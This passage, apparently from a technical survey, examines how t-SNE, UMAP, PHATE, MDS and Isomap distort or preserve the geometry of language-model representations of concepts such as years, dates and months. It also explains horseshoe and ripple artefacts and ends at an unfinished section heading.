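Here vᵢⱼ is the weight of a link in the original graph, and wᵢⱼ is its weight on the map, which falls with distance. Cosine determines which items count as neighbours and how strong their links are. Cosine distance and chord distance give the same neighbours but can give different link weights.

De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, which makes its clusters more compact. In both methods, the gaps between clusters do not indicate the original distances. Fischer and Ma point out that cluster sizes are also unreliable, because clusters of very different sizes can take up the same amount of space on the map.

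t-SNE and UMAP can also break a continuous path into pieces. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that both fragmented the developmental path of human forebrain cells, and that UMAP did worse. In de Bodt and colleagues' data on primate brain cells, t-SNE did worse. If a map of years or temperatures shows separate clusters, the method may have created them.

PHATE, which biologists use for developing cells, was designed for continuous paths. It imagines a random walk that steps from each item to others with a probability that falls with distance. After a chosen number of steps, every item has a list of probabilities of where its walk has ended. If pᵢ is the list for item i, PHATE computes

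distance between i and j = |log pᵢ − log pⱼ|

and applies metric MDS to these distances. Cosine can enter through the step probabilities. Because the walks combine many routes, a single false link between distant items does less damage than it does in Isomap, which uses only the shortest route.

PHATE showed the developmental path of the primate cells clearly, but de Bodt and colleagues found its map of the Wikipedia paragraphs hard to interpret, probably because the paragraphs don't lie along continuous paths. Gong (2026), in *Geometric Patterns of Meaning*, applied PHATE to word embeddings from the model Qwen3-0.6B and saw clusters, branches and a spiral of numbers. But Gong had compared pictures from twelve methods and chosen PHATE for its balance of clusters and branches, so their appearance on its maps is weak evidence about the embeddings.

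### The argument over the elephant

Chari and Pachter argue that biologists should stop relying on t-SNE and UMAP maps for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after mapping. On average, the two lists shared fewer than 30% of the cells that appeared in either. They also found more than 2.5 million small groups of cells that were equidistant in the original data. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but the two kinds of group looked alike on the map.

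The best-known example in "The specious art of single-cell genomics" is Picasso, a neural network that arranges cells in any outline, including an elephant. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and sometimes better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but objected that the scores measure only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They instead tested whether a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map had the same type as the cell. Accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62% for PCA and the elephant. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which might have favoured some methods, so Lause, Berens and Kobak repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

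The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that the maps distort distances and advise against calculating anything from them. They also found that no method kept more than 40% of the exact neighbours, and they attribute the high accuracy to the wrong neighbours usually coming from nearby. Their defence therefore supports using the maps to find groups, which is what most biologists want, but not to show that a model's representations of the months form an evenly spaced ring.

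Theory partly supports the critics. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove that for almost all patterns of neighbours among n items, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and others apart grows with the logarithm of n. Any two-dimensional map of a large set with such a pattern must therefore misplace some neighbours. Paths and cycles are exceptions that fit in a fixed, small number of dimensions, and we would expect years to form a path and months a cycle.

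Chari and Pachter cite a theorem to say that keeping the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That number applies to the worst case, since 10,000 points on a circle need only two dimensions.

### Trustworthiness

A map's neighbours deserve a check of their own. *A New Method for Performance Analysis in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2017) credits the usual measure, trustworthiness, to Jarkko Venna and Samuel Kaski in 2001. For each item, it looks for false neighbours, which are among the k nearest on the map but not among the k nearest in the original data. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) gives the formula

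T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σ (rᵢⱼ − k)

where the sum runs over all false neighbours j of every item i, and rᵢⱼ is j's original rank by distance from i. A false neighbour that was originally the eighth nearest costs more than one that was the fourth. For a companion measure, continuity, the same formula penalises original neighbours that have moved away, using their ranks on the map.

Both measures use only ranks, so they give the same result for cosine distance, chord distance and angle. A perfect score is 1, but a random arrangement scores about 0.5 on average, so 0.6 is poor.

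A map can have high trustworthiness and still show the wrong shape. Suppose it cuts open the ring of twelve hours and straightens it into a line. With k = 2, only the two end points gain a false neighbour, so trustworthiness is still about 0.98. Continuity falls to 0.91 because the end points were neighbours on the ring and are now at opposite ends of the line. Anyone claiming that items form a loop should report both scores and check the pair where the loop closes.

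### Choosing a method for a claim

A map can support a claim only if the method tries to preserve the property that the claim is about.

| Claim | Suitable method | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The items have a certain spacing, such as an even ring | Classical MDS of chord distances | All the eigenvalues, and maps from resampled prompts |
| Some pairs are closer than others, by an unknown amount | Non-metric MDS | Stress compared with shuffled tables |
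| The items fall into groups | t-SNE or UMAP, to suggest the groups | Original cosines within and between the groups |
| The items follow a continuous or branching path | PHATE or Isomap | Continuity, and new items that should land in the gaps |

Patterns seen on a flat map should finally be checked in the full embeddings, because the map may have dropped most of the variation. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* does this well. On an MDS map of CLIP embeddings, scenes with two objects lay roughly between the scenes that showed each object alone. This suggested that a scene's embedding is roughly a sum of one vector per object, so the researchers built such sums in the full space and compared them with the real embeddings. The sums explained 90% of the variance for text and 75–78% for three sets of images. A random model reached 47% on the text.

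## When nearby cosines reveal the true distances

Straight-line distances between embeddings can mislead even when a model has arranged a concept perfectly. For example, if the vectors for the dates of the year follow a loop that bends through many dimensions, the loop may fold back and bring January close to May. Modell and colleagues proved that distances along such a loop can still match the calendar. Their proof only requires the cosines to be reliable for dates that are close together, which is a reason to trust the small entries of a dissimilarity matrix and replace the large ones.

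### A concept as a set of values with distances

Modell and colleagues define a feature, their word for a concept that a model represents, as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between every two of them. For dates, the values are the 365 days, and the distance is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way round the year. For years, the values lie on a line. A hierarchy of categories could use distances along a tree, and a feature that is only present or absent has a single value. The researcher has to propose the distance and then test it.

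An activation usually represents many features at once. Modell and colleagues assume that it is a sum with one term for each feature:

activation = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

Each v is a unit vector whose direction depends on the feature's value, and each ρ is a positive number that measures how strongly the feature is present. The theory concerns the directions of one feature, so the researcher first has to separate that feature from the others.

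### Two hypotheses

The direction φ(z) represents the value z. The correspondence hypothesis is that φ is continuous and one-to-one, so a small change in the value changes the direction only slightly, and no two values share a direction. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the inverse of φ is also continuous, so the directions have the same topology as the values. For example, a line of years becomes a curve that never crosses itself, and a cycle of dates becomes a loop.

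The cosine hypothesis is that, for some function g and some cut-off ε,

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²) whenever d(z, z′) ≤ ε

where d is the distance between values. The function g must have a continuous second derivative and a negative slope at zero, g′(0) < 0. Two dates a day apart must therefore have the same cosine in March as in October. For pairs beyond the cut-off, the hypothesis puts no condition on the cosines.

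### Why path lengths agree

Given both hypotheses, take any path through the values, such as the days from 1 January to 1 May, and follow the corresponding path through the directions. Modell and colleagues' theorem is

length along the directions = √(−2g′(0)) × length through the values

The factor is the same for every path, so it only sets the unit of length. The path that is shortest before scaling is also shortest after it, and the researcher doesn't need to know g.

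To prove this, cut the path into n short steps. If a step covers the distance d, the squared chord distance between its ends is 2 − 2cos, which the cosine hypothesis turns into 2 − 2g(d²). Since g(0) = 1, expanding g around zero gives

chord² = −2g′(0) d² + an error of order d⁴

Taking the square root gives a chord length of √(−2g′(0)) × d, with an error of at most a multiple of d². If the path has length L and each of its n steps covers at most L/n, the errors add up to at most a multiple of L²/n, which goes to zero as the steps get shorter. The sum of the chords approaches the length of the path traced by the directions, and the sum of the d's approaches L.

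A made-up example shows how different the long chords can be. Let t be the date as an angle around the year, and suppose a model represents it by

φ(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 3t, sin 3t) / √2

The cosine between two dates is then ½(cos t + cos 3t), where t is now the angle between them. It depends only on the interval, so both hypotheses hold, and the factor is √5. For the first day of each month, the distances are:

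| Months apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.43 | −1 |
| Chord distance | 1.06 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.69 | 2 |
| Sum of one-month chords | 1.06 | 2.13 | 3.19 | 4.26 | 5.32 | 6.39 |

January is closer to May than to March in straight-line distance. Classical MDS of the chord distances gives four equal eigenvalues, two for waves with one cycle per year and two for waves with three, so a two-dimensional map need not show the months in calendar order. The sums in the last row are exactly proportional to the distances between months on the calendar.

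### What fails without each hypothesis

The cosine hypothesis already implies that φ is continuous and gives nearby values different directions. The correspondence hypothesis adds only that distant values can't share a direction. If a model represented the time of day by its position on a 12-hour clock face, 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. would have the same direction, and no measurement on the vectors could separate them. A curve that crosses itself at a single point would also be a problem, because the shortest route could switch branches at the crossing.

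Without the cosine hypothesis, the spacing can be lost even when the order is preserved. The square in g(d²) also matters. If the cosine fell in proportion to d instead of d², each of n equal steps would have a chord proportional to 1/√n. Their total length would grow like √n as n increases, so the curve would be infinitely long.

The theorem also needs a continuous range of values. The seven weekdays are separate points with no path between them, and they satisfy the cosine hypothesis trivially because the cut-off can be shorter than a day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found no inputs that systematically filled the gaps between weekdays, so the theorem can't show that a model spaces the days of the week evenly. Dates and years are better cases because they sample their ranges more finely.

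### Isomap, step by step

Joshua Tenenbaum, Vin de Silva and John Langford introduced Isomap in 2000 to map points that lie on a curved surface. It has three steps:

1. Link each item to its k nearest neighbours, or to every item within a radius ε, and record the distance along each link.
2. For every pair of items, find the shortest route along the links and add up its distances.
3. Apply classical MDS to the table of route lengths.

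The calculation doesn't use the long chords. In the twelve-month example, k = 2 links each month to the months before and after it, and the last row of the table lists the route lengths.

If the items lie along an open curve, the route lengths fit a straight line exactly. If they lie on a loop, the route lengths are proportional to the angles on the clock face, so scaling again produces a perfect circle in two dimensions, along with negative eigenvalues and a ripple in the third dimension.

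The result is sensitive to k, because a few false links can corrupt the distances between many pairs. With k = 4, January also gets links to May and September, its next-nearest months by straight-line distance. The route from January to May shrinks from 4.26 to 1.22, and the route to July from 6.39 to 3.35. Denser sampling helps. With all 365 dates on the same curve, each date would have about 70 correct neighbours before the first false one.

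### From hidden positions to embeddings

The theorem grew out of work on networks. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, in *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance* (2021), asked how to recover hidden positions from a table of similarities,

Aᵢⱼ = f(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) + noise

where Zᵢ is the unknown position of item i and f is an unknown function. They take the main eigenvectors of A and scale each by the square root of its eigenvalue's size, much as classical MDS does with B. This places the items near a curved surface in several dimensions. If f depends only on the distance between two positions and falls with its square near zero, path lengths on the surface are proportional to the hidden distances. The researchers therefore apply Isomap as a second stage.

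A table of cosines between embeddings is also a table of similarities, so the same reasoning applies. Its eigendecomposition gives the length-normalised vectors, up to a rotation or reflection.

In a simulation, Whiteley and colleagues generated networks from points on a square grid, and the error in the recovered positions shrank as the number of points rose from 100 to 6,400. They also used a network of about 10,000 airports, linking two airports if there was at least one direct flight between them in a month. The map of the United States was warped until they applied Isomap, which put New York and Los Angeles at opposite ends of the country. They warn that the method is likely to work poorly with few items, and researchers who map concepts usually have few.

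### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues used the first two steps of Isomap, then compared the shortest-path lengths directly with the distances they had proposed. They chose the smallest number of neighbors, k, that kept the graph connected.

Modell and colleagues also studied the years 1900 to 1999, using activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Engels and colleagues had already isolated the representations of years with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Modell and colleagues scaled the resulting vectors to length one, linked each to its ten nearest neighbours, and ranked the years by the length of the route from 1900 along these links. The ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.99 with the true order and a Kendall correlation of 0.97, which means that about 98.5% of all pairs of years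 were in the right order.

Modell and colleagues found that the route lengths fit log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, but did not fit plain years. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and half the century's length comes after 1970.

Dates such as "1st January" were embedded with an OpenAI model. The route lengths correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates, counted round the year. The cosines themselves followed the calendar only for nearby dates, which is all the theory requires.

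The third test used colour names from an online survey. The names appeared in the order of the colour wheel, but the evidence for matching distances was weak. One likely reason is that Modell and colleagues compared colours by hue alone, which ignores differences in lightness. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that colours in a language model lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension.

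### How much the correlations prove

Distances can be highly correlated even when the spacing is uneven. For the years 1900 to 1999, distances on the scale log(2019 − year) have a correlation of about 0.93 with differences in years, although the steps between consecutive years on the log scale vary almost sixfold. The dates could therefore be somewhat unevenly spaced despite the correlation of 0.97. A plot of the gap between each date and the next would show any unevenness better.

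The logarithmic scale for the years, which Modell and colleagues chose only after plain years had failed, is a more serious problem. The scale counts back from 2019, GPT-2's release year, but the data barely test that specific choice. Distances on the scale log(2030 − year) have a correlation above 0.99 with those on the scale log(2019 − year), so counting back from 2030 would have fitted almost as well.

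Similarity ratings from other models make it less likely that the stretched recent years are a quirk of GPT-2, although these ratings are answers, not distances between activations. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve language models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. In most of the models, a logarithmic scale centred on 2025 predicted the ratings better than the logarithm of the year itself or the number of digits that differ. Li and colleagues chose 2025 in advance for this comparison. When they estimated the centre separately, five models had a fairly clear one, ranging from 2010 to 2024.

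Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, found a similar pattern for durations. They gave seven models scenarios with time horizons from one day to 500 years and projected the average activations onto the direction that best separated short horizons from long ones. Position along that direction rose with the logarithm of the duration. Averaged across each model's layers, the logarithm explained between 90% and 95% of the variance in position. Since 2019 − year is also a duration, the two results are consistent. However, a projection onto one direction can't show whether distances along the whole curve are logarithmic.

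### Projection and false links

The dates and colours matched a simple distance only after Modell and colleagues reduced the embeddings to their first few principal components, computed without subtracting the mean. Being able to choose the number of components gives a researcher another way to make the data fit.

Noise is a good reason to reduce the dimensions first. Independent noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so it most distorts the short steps that Isomap relies on. If noise adds 0.01 to each squared distance, steps of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.14 and 0.22, and the second is no longer twice the first. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) proved in *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* that, in their model of noisy data, PCA recovers the noise-free points up to a rotation or reflection as the number of items grows and the number of coordinates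 grows faster.

That theorem does not fully answer the objection, because Modell and colleagues doubt that the discarded components were noise. Many of these components had clear structure, which the researchers attribute to similarities in meaning beyond the calendar or the colour wheel. For instance, the first of January resembles the first of July in ways unrelated to the season. The result for dates therefore applies to a part of the embedding that the researchers selected, not to the cosine between two full embeddings.

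False links are also a practical problem. Modell and colleagues say that a researcher often has to remove links by hand to get reasonable distances. This is risky if the researcher removes the links that contradict the expected shape. It would be safer to fix the rule for removing links in advance and report results for several values of k and several numbers of components.

Whiteley and colleagues ran two tests in 2025 where the true positions were known, and the method succeeded in one and failed in the other. The successful test used 72 photographs of a car, taken every five degrees around a circle. They reduced each photograph from 110,592 pixels to 11 components and linked it to its two nearest neighbours. Route lengths along these links were nearly proportional to the distances between the camera positions.

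The other test used daily temperatures in 265 towns and cities. The shortest route from Tallinn to Tripoli went through Sweden, Norway, Britain, Ireland, France and Spain, then back through France to Italy. Towns on either side of a sea can have more similar weather than towns on either side of a mountain range, so the links were not errors in the usual sense. The cosine hypothesis was false here, since equal distances on the ground did not produce equal similarities. It could also be false for embeddings if, for example, a model represented historical dates partly by which war was going on.

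### Tokens that fail a test of smoothness

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and it must have the same dimension everywhere. For small r, the number of points within a distance r of a given point on a D-dimensional manifold grows like r to the power D, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is a straight line with slope D. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53.

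If the slope changes significantly, the neighbourhood is not a manifold, or it curves too sharply for the test. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser structure, called a fibre bundle, in which the slope may fall as the radius grows but may not rise. They applied both tests to the input embeddings of every token in four models:

| Model | Tokens | Not a manifold | Not a fibre bundle, at small and large radii |
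|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 and 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 and 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 and 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 and 0 |

About one token in a thousand fails the manifold test, but a single failure is enough to show that the whole set is not a smooth manifold. The test can only reject, so it doesn't confirm that the set is a manifold near the other tokens. Robinson and colleagues warn that path lengths between tokens can be very unstable and may have nothing to do with meaning.

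The result is consistent with Modell and colleagues' theory, which concerns the directions for one feature at a time. A vocabulary contains dates, colours, punctuation and fragments of words, and there is no reason these should all form one smooth surface. Modell and colleagues also use the word "manifold" loosely, for any set with the same topology as the feature's values, so a branching tree would qualify. In addition, Robinson and colleagues tested the vectors that enter the first layer, while the vectors for years came from layer 7 and those for dates from a model that embeds whole phrases.

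The objection still partly applies inside a model. Robinson and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the input embeddings persist into a model's output, and that longer contexts do not reliably remove them. Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or can only begin a word, and some have several meanings. Anyone using Isomap should therefore build the graph only from inputs about the concept being studied, and check that no item depends on an ambiguous token.

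### Path lengths and the model's answers

Modell and colleagues compared path lengths with distances that people had proposed. Wurgaft and colleagues instead compared them with distances between the model's own answers. For each concept, they averaged the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave to every possible answer, such as the seven days, and fitted a second curve through these averages. They then correlated distances along that curve with two kinds of distance between activations:

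| Concept | Along the activation curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Path lengths did better every time, but the comparison is biased in their favour. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted both curves through the items in their known order, so distances along both must grow as items get farther apart in that order. This is also why the two scales for years had a correlation of 0.93 despite their very different spacing. The result for months is lower than that. With letters and ages, uneven gaps also tend to average out over long stretches, which raises the correlation. A fairer test would compare only the gaps between neighbouring items.

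Following the curve is not always worthwhile. Gupta and Shenk found that in early layers the curve of time horizons was more than 1.5 times as long as the straight line between its ends, but in middle layers the two were nearly equal in length. They also steered the seven models along both routes, using prompts that either named the time horizon or only implied it. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and prompt type, the two routes differed by at most 0.0005 on a measure of how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones. The curve did better in only three combinations, and by a wide margin only for Gemma 2 2B with implied horizons.

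## Why circles, horseshoes and ripples appear

Years, ages and time horizons have a linear order, but multidimensional scaling usually places them along a curve. The statistician David Kendall described this pattern in 1970 while working on how to order archaeological finds by age. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect, and ecologists call it the horseshoe effect. The mathematics behind it also explains why months form a ring, and why both rings and horseshoes seem to ripple when a researcher plots a third dimension.

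### Four hundred and one legislators

The best-analysed horseshoe comes from the US House of Representatives. Diaconis and colleagues took 669 votes from 2005 and the 401 members who voted on at least 90% of them. Their distance d between two members is roughly the share of votes on which the two disagreed. They trusted small distances more than large ones, so they replaced d with

P = 1 − exp(−d)

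which is almost equal to d for small distances and levels off for large ones. In three dimensions, classical MDS drew two curved bands, one for each party, which they call twin horseshoes.

To explain the bands, they proposed a simple model of voting. Each member has a position on a line from 0 (the political left) to 1 (the political right). Each bill has a cut-point on the same line, and members to its left vote one way while those to its right vote the other. If the cut-points are spread evenly along the line, the chance that two members disagree equals the distance between them. Classical MDS would produce a straight line from these distances, but it produces a horseshoe when P is used instead.

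For two parties, the model sets P to 1 between any Democrat and any Republican. The first axis then separates the parties, the second spreads out the members of one party, and the third spreads out the members of the other. The predicted eigenvalues are 0.37, 0.069 and 0.069, and the real ones were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063. The second and third eigenvalues are close in both cases, but the first is 17 times the second in the data and only about five times in the model, which suggests that the parties were farther apart than in the model.

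The order of members along the bands mostly agreed with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. Among the exceptions, the Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht each took the liberal side on three of the group's 20 chosen votes, but never on the same vote, and they ranked 248th and 373rd on the map. A member's position along the horseshoe reflects who votes with whom, and the researcher adds the label "left to right". The same caution applies to a curve of years in a language model.

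### Why a straight order bends

Suppose that evenly spaced items fill the line from 0 to 1 and that the similarity of items at x and y is exp(−|x − y|). With very many items, an eigenvector becomes a function f(x) that satisfies

∫ exp(−|x − y|) f(y) dy = λ f(x)

Differentiate both sides twice with respect to x. The exponential is its own second derivative except at y = x, where its slope jumps from +1 to −1. That corner contributes −2f(x), so

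λf″ = λf − 2f

f″ = −k² f, with k² = 2/λ − 1

Only sines and cosines satisfy this equation. Double centring leaves the sines unchanged, subtracts a constant from the cosines and slightly shifts their frequencies. The ends of the line determine which frequencies are possible. For the sines, k must satisfy tan(k/2) = −k, and for the cosines tan(k/2) = k/(2 + 3k²). The lowest solutions are 3.67 and 6.39, so the first two coordinates on the map are, apart from their scale and a small constant,

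sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

The first coordinate rises from one end of the order to the other. The second is low at both ends and high in the middle, so plotting it against the first gives an arch. These two axes account for 52% and 18% of the variation.

The first coordinate stops rising at x = 0.93 and turns back, as it does at the other end, so the tips curl slightly inwards. Ecologists use this curl to distinguish a horseshoe from an arch. *LMdist*, a paper on measuring distances between ecological samples, describes the horseshoe as the more extreme form, in which the two ends seem to attract each other. The curl grows as similarity falls faster with distance. In the example above, similarity falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over the whole line, and the gap between the tips is 96% of the horseshoe's full width. If similarity falls by that factor over a tenth of the line,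 the gap is only 47% of the width, and the map starts to look like a ring.

The bend can also appear without an exponential. Suppose four legislators, in political order, vote on three bills, and each bill's cut-point falls between a different pair of neighbours. With votes written as zeros and ones, their records are 000, 100, 110 and 111. Neighbours are 1 apart in straight-line distance, but the first and third are √2 apart and the first and last √3. The records are corners of a cube, and the path from the first to the last follows three edges at right angles to one another, because each step changes the vote on a different bill. Classical MDS places the four in an arch, at (−0.85, 0.35), (−0.35, −0.35), (0.35, −0.35) and (0.85, 0.35). With many legislators and bills, the arch becomes an exact parabola.

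Diaconis and colleagues offer a possible reason why horseshoes are so common. Tables like theirs have a property called total positivity, which makes each successive eigenvector change sign one more time along the order. When the first coordinate changes sign once and the second changes sign twice, plotting them against each other normally gives some kind of arch.

### Word embeddings as a kind of scaling

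The items on a map of embeddings are words, so the next step is to ask where their similarities come from. Karkada and colleagues start from how often two words occur near each other. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word alone, they define

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This number is positive for words that occur together more often than chance predicts and negative for words that do so less often. In earlier work, Karkada and others showed that word2vec approximately learns the main eigenvectors of this table, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue's size. Classical MDS does the same with its table of dot products. Word2vec is therefore close to a scaling method applied to a whole vocabulary.

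Their central assumption is a symmetry in which Mᵢⱼ depends only on the interval between two words on a common scale, such as months or years. March and May should then have the same value as August and October. In English Wikipedia, the values for both months and years fall off roughly exponentially with the interval.

For the months, the interval counts the shorter way round the year. Every row of the table then contains the same numbers, shifted along, as in the idealised week and the clock face. The eigenvectors of such a table are again waves, so the embedding of a date x is proportional to

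(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, a₃ cos 3πx, …)

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

Here x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, and the width σ is the interval over which the exponential falls by a factor of e. For σ = 1, which is half a year, the squared amplitudes are 0.184, 0.049 and 0.022, and each occurs twice, once for the cosine and once for the sine. The first two components trace a perfect circle and account for about 59% of the variance.

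Increasing the width barely helps, because two dimensions can never hold more than 6/π², or 61%, of the variance. The noisy clock face also had 61% of its variance in two dimensions, but noise spread the rest evenly over nine other axes, whereas here the remaining eigenvalues fall off in pairs. A researcher who finds that a ring of months accounts for only 60% of the variance should therefore check the remaining eigenvalues before blaming noise.

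Years don't wrap round, so their formula resembles the one for legislators:

(a₁ sin k₁x, a₂ cos k₂x, a₃ sin k₃x, a₄ cos k₄x, …)

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)

The period runs from x = −1 to x = 1, and each wave is shifted to have zero mean and scaled to the same overall size before it is multiplied by aₙ. The frequencies satisfy tan k = −σk for the sines and tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines. For a width of σ = 1, the first three frequencies are 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91, with squared amplitudes of 0.391, 0.170 and 0.080. The first two components form an open curve and account for 65% of the variance.

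### Ripples

Both formulas continue past the second component, and these higher-frequency waves are the ripples. On a three-dimensional map of the months, the third axis is a wave that completes two cycles per year, so the ring rises and dips twice, like the edge of a saddle. Modell and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in Mistral's representations of the weekdays.

Some ripples come from the choice of distance instead, like the three rises and falls on the clock face's angle map. Kassab's formula for scaling angles or path lengths around an even circle contains only waves with an odd number of rises, so counting the rises can help to separate the two causes. Three rises on a map of path lengths may come from the choice of distance alone. A regular wave with two rises can't come from scaling an even circle this way, so it points to a feature of the vectors, or at least to an uneven ring.

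The ripples also let a linear probe recover the year, even though the years lie on a curve. The probe adds up the coordinates with fixed weights, and a sum of waves with increasing frequencies can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues trained such probes on 60 of the years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on the others. Each additional component made the predictions more accurate, until there were about as many components as training years and the probe began to overfit. A linear probe's success is therefore not evidence that the years lie on a straight line.

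### How well the formulas fit

Karkada and colleagues made word embeddings from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000, and estimated σ from the same text. The months formed the predicted ring and the years formed the predicted open curve. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted waves. Activations for months and years in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, had similar shapes.

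Theory and data were compared mostly by eye, and they differ in several places. "May" sits off the ring in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so it was left out when the components were computed. In Gemma, the prompt "The month of the year is May" largely corrected this. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses far more than the years around them. Gemma splits years into digits, which makes 1735, 1835 and 1935 more alike than the theory predicts. The formulas fit the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well, but usually get their overall size wrong. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so the theory's agreement with language models is an empirical observation.

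The ring appears even without the effect of sentences that list several months on the month–month statistics. Karkada and colleagues describe their test of this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they actually edited the co-occurrence table, setting every month–month entry to the value expected by chance and leaving the other entries unchanged. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months, again without "May", still formed a ring in the right order.

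This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. If N words vary with the seasons, the eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, while the number of edited entries stays at 144, so for a large vocabulary the edit hardly moves the main eigenvectors. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the edited entries, but one with 1,000 has to compress the table, which restores the ring.

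Ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, while the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers picked the seasonal words by how their similarity to the months varied over the calendar, which makes the result less surprising. Still, it shows that the months don't need to occur together for their order to be recovered. The test with Wikipedia's full vocabulary is stronger evidence because it involved no such selection.

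### The same problem in terms of cosines

The voting study and the study of word embeddings lead to the same calculation. Suppose that the cosine between two embeddings is exp(−d), where d is the distance between the items on a line. The squared chord distance is then

2(1 − cos θ) = 2(1 − exp(−d)) = 2P

Double centring then gives

B = −½ H(2P)H = 2 × (−½ HPH)

The table in the last bracket is the one in Diaconis and colleagues' theorems, which double-centre P without squaring it first. The chord-distance map therefore has the same eigenvectors as their problem and eigenvalues twice as large, so it has the same shape at a larger scale.

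The legislator problem is a special case of the formula for years. Karkada and colleagues' line runs from −1 to 1, so when the width σ is 2, similarity falls by a factor of e from one end to the other. Substituting σ = 2 and k = a/2 into their two conditions gives tan(a/2) = −a and tan(a/2) = a/(2 + 3a²), which are the conditions for the legislators.

### An artefact or a real bend?

Ecologists have argued about horseshoes for decades. They often compare samples along a gradient, such as soils from acidic to alkaline, and expect the samples to fall on a straight line. In the early 1980s, they usually considered the curve a mathematical artefact, and some researchers used a method called detrending to flatten it. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* still lists the horseshoe among known artefacts. It attributes it to dissimilarity measures that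 do not reflect distance along a gradient once samples have nothing in common.

*Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* (Morton, Toran and colleagues, 2017) accepts that cause but disputes that the horseshoe is an artifact. In its simplest example, each sample contains ten species in equal amounts, and each step along the gradient replaces one species with a new one. The cosine similarity between samples s steps apart is 1 − s/10 until it reaches zero at ten steps. All pairs at least ten steps apart are equally distant, so the first sample is as far from the eleventh as from the twenty-first. Points with these distances cannot lie on a straight line in any number of dimensions, so the samples follow a bent path even before they are mapped.

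To test this, Morton and colleagues designed a distance that keeps growing along the gradient. With it, the horseshoe disappeared in a set of 88 soil samples and in a study of decomposing mice. But the new distance uses the known order of the samples, which weakens the test because such a distance tends to produce a line whatever caused the original curve. The table of species is better evidence, since anyone can check that its rows bend.

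Embeddings normalised to length one lie on a sphere, and a straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so three different normalised embeddings never lie on a line. If a map of their chord distances shows a horseshoe, the bend is in the normalised vectors themselves, and scaling has only projected it into two dimensions.

A concept can vary along a single dimension even when its vectors lie on a curve. The path through the four voting records turns a right angle at every step, although the legislators differ only in how far right they are politically. It is a mistake to read the curve as a second property of the years or the legislators, or to assume that the model stores them along a line. Flattening the curve by detrending would hide a real feature of the vectors, and Morton and colleagues also report the objection that the result depends on settings with no principled values.

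One kind of bend comes from the researcher's procedure of scaling vectors to length one. For example, the raw vectors (1, t), with t running from −3 to 3, lie on a straight line, but scaling them spreads them over an arc of 143 degrees, and the chord-distance map shows a clear arch. PCA of the raw vectors would show the straight line, so it's worth drawing both plots.

### What a loop is evidence for

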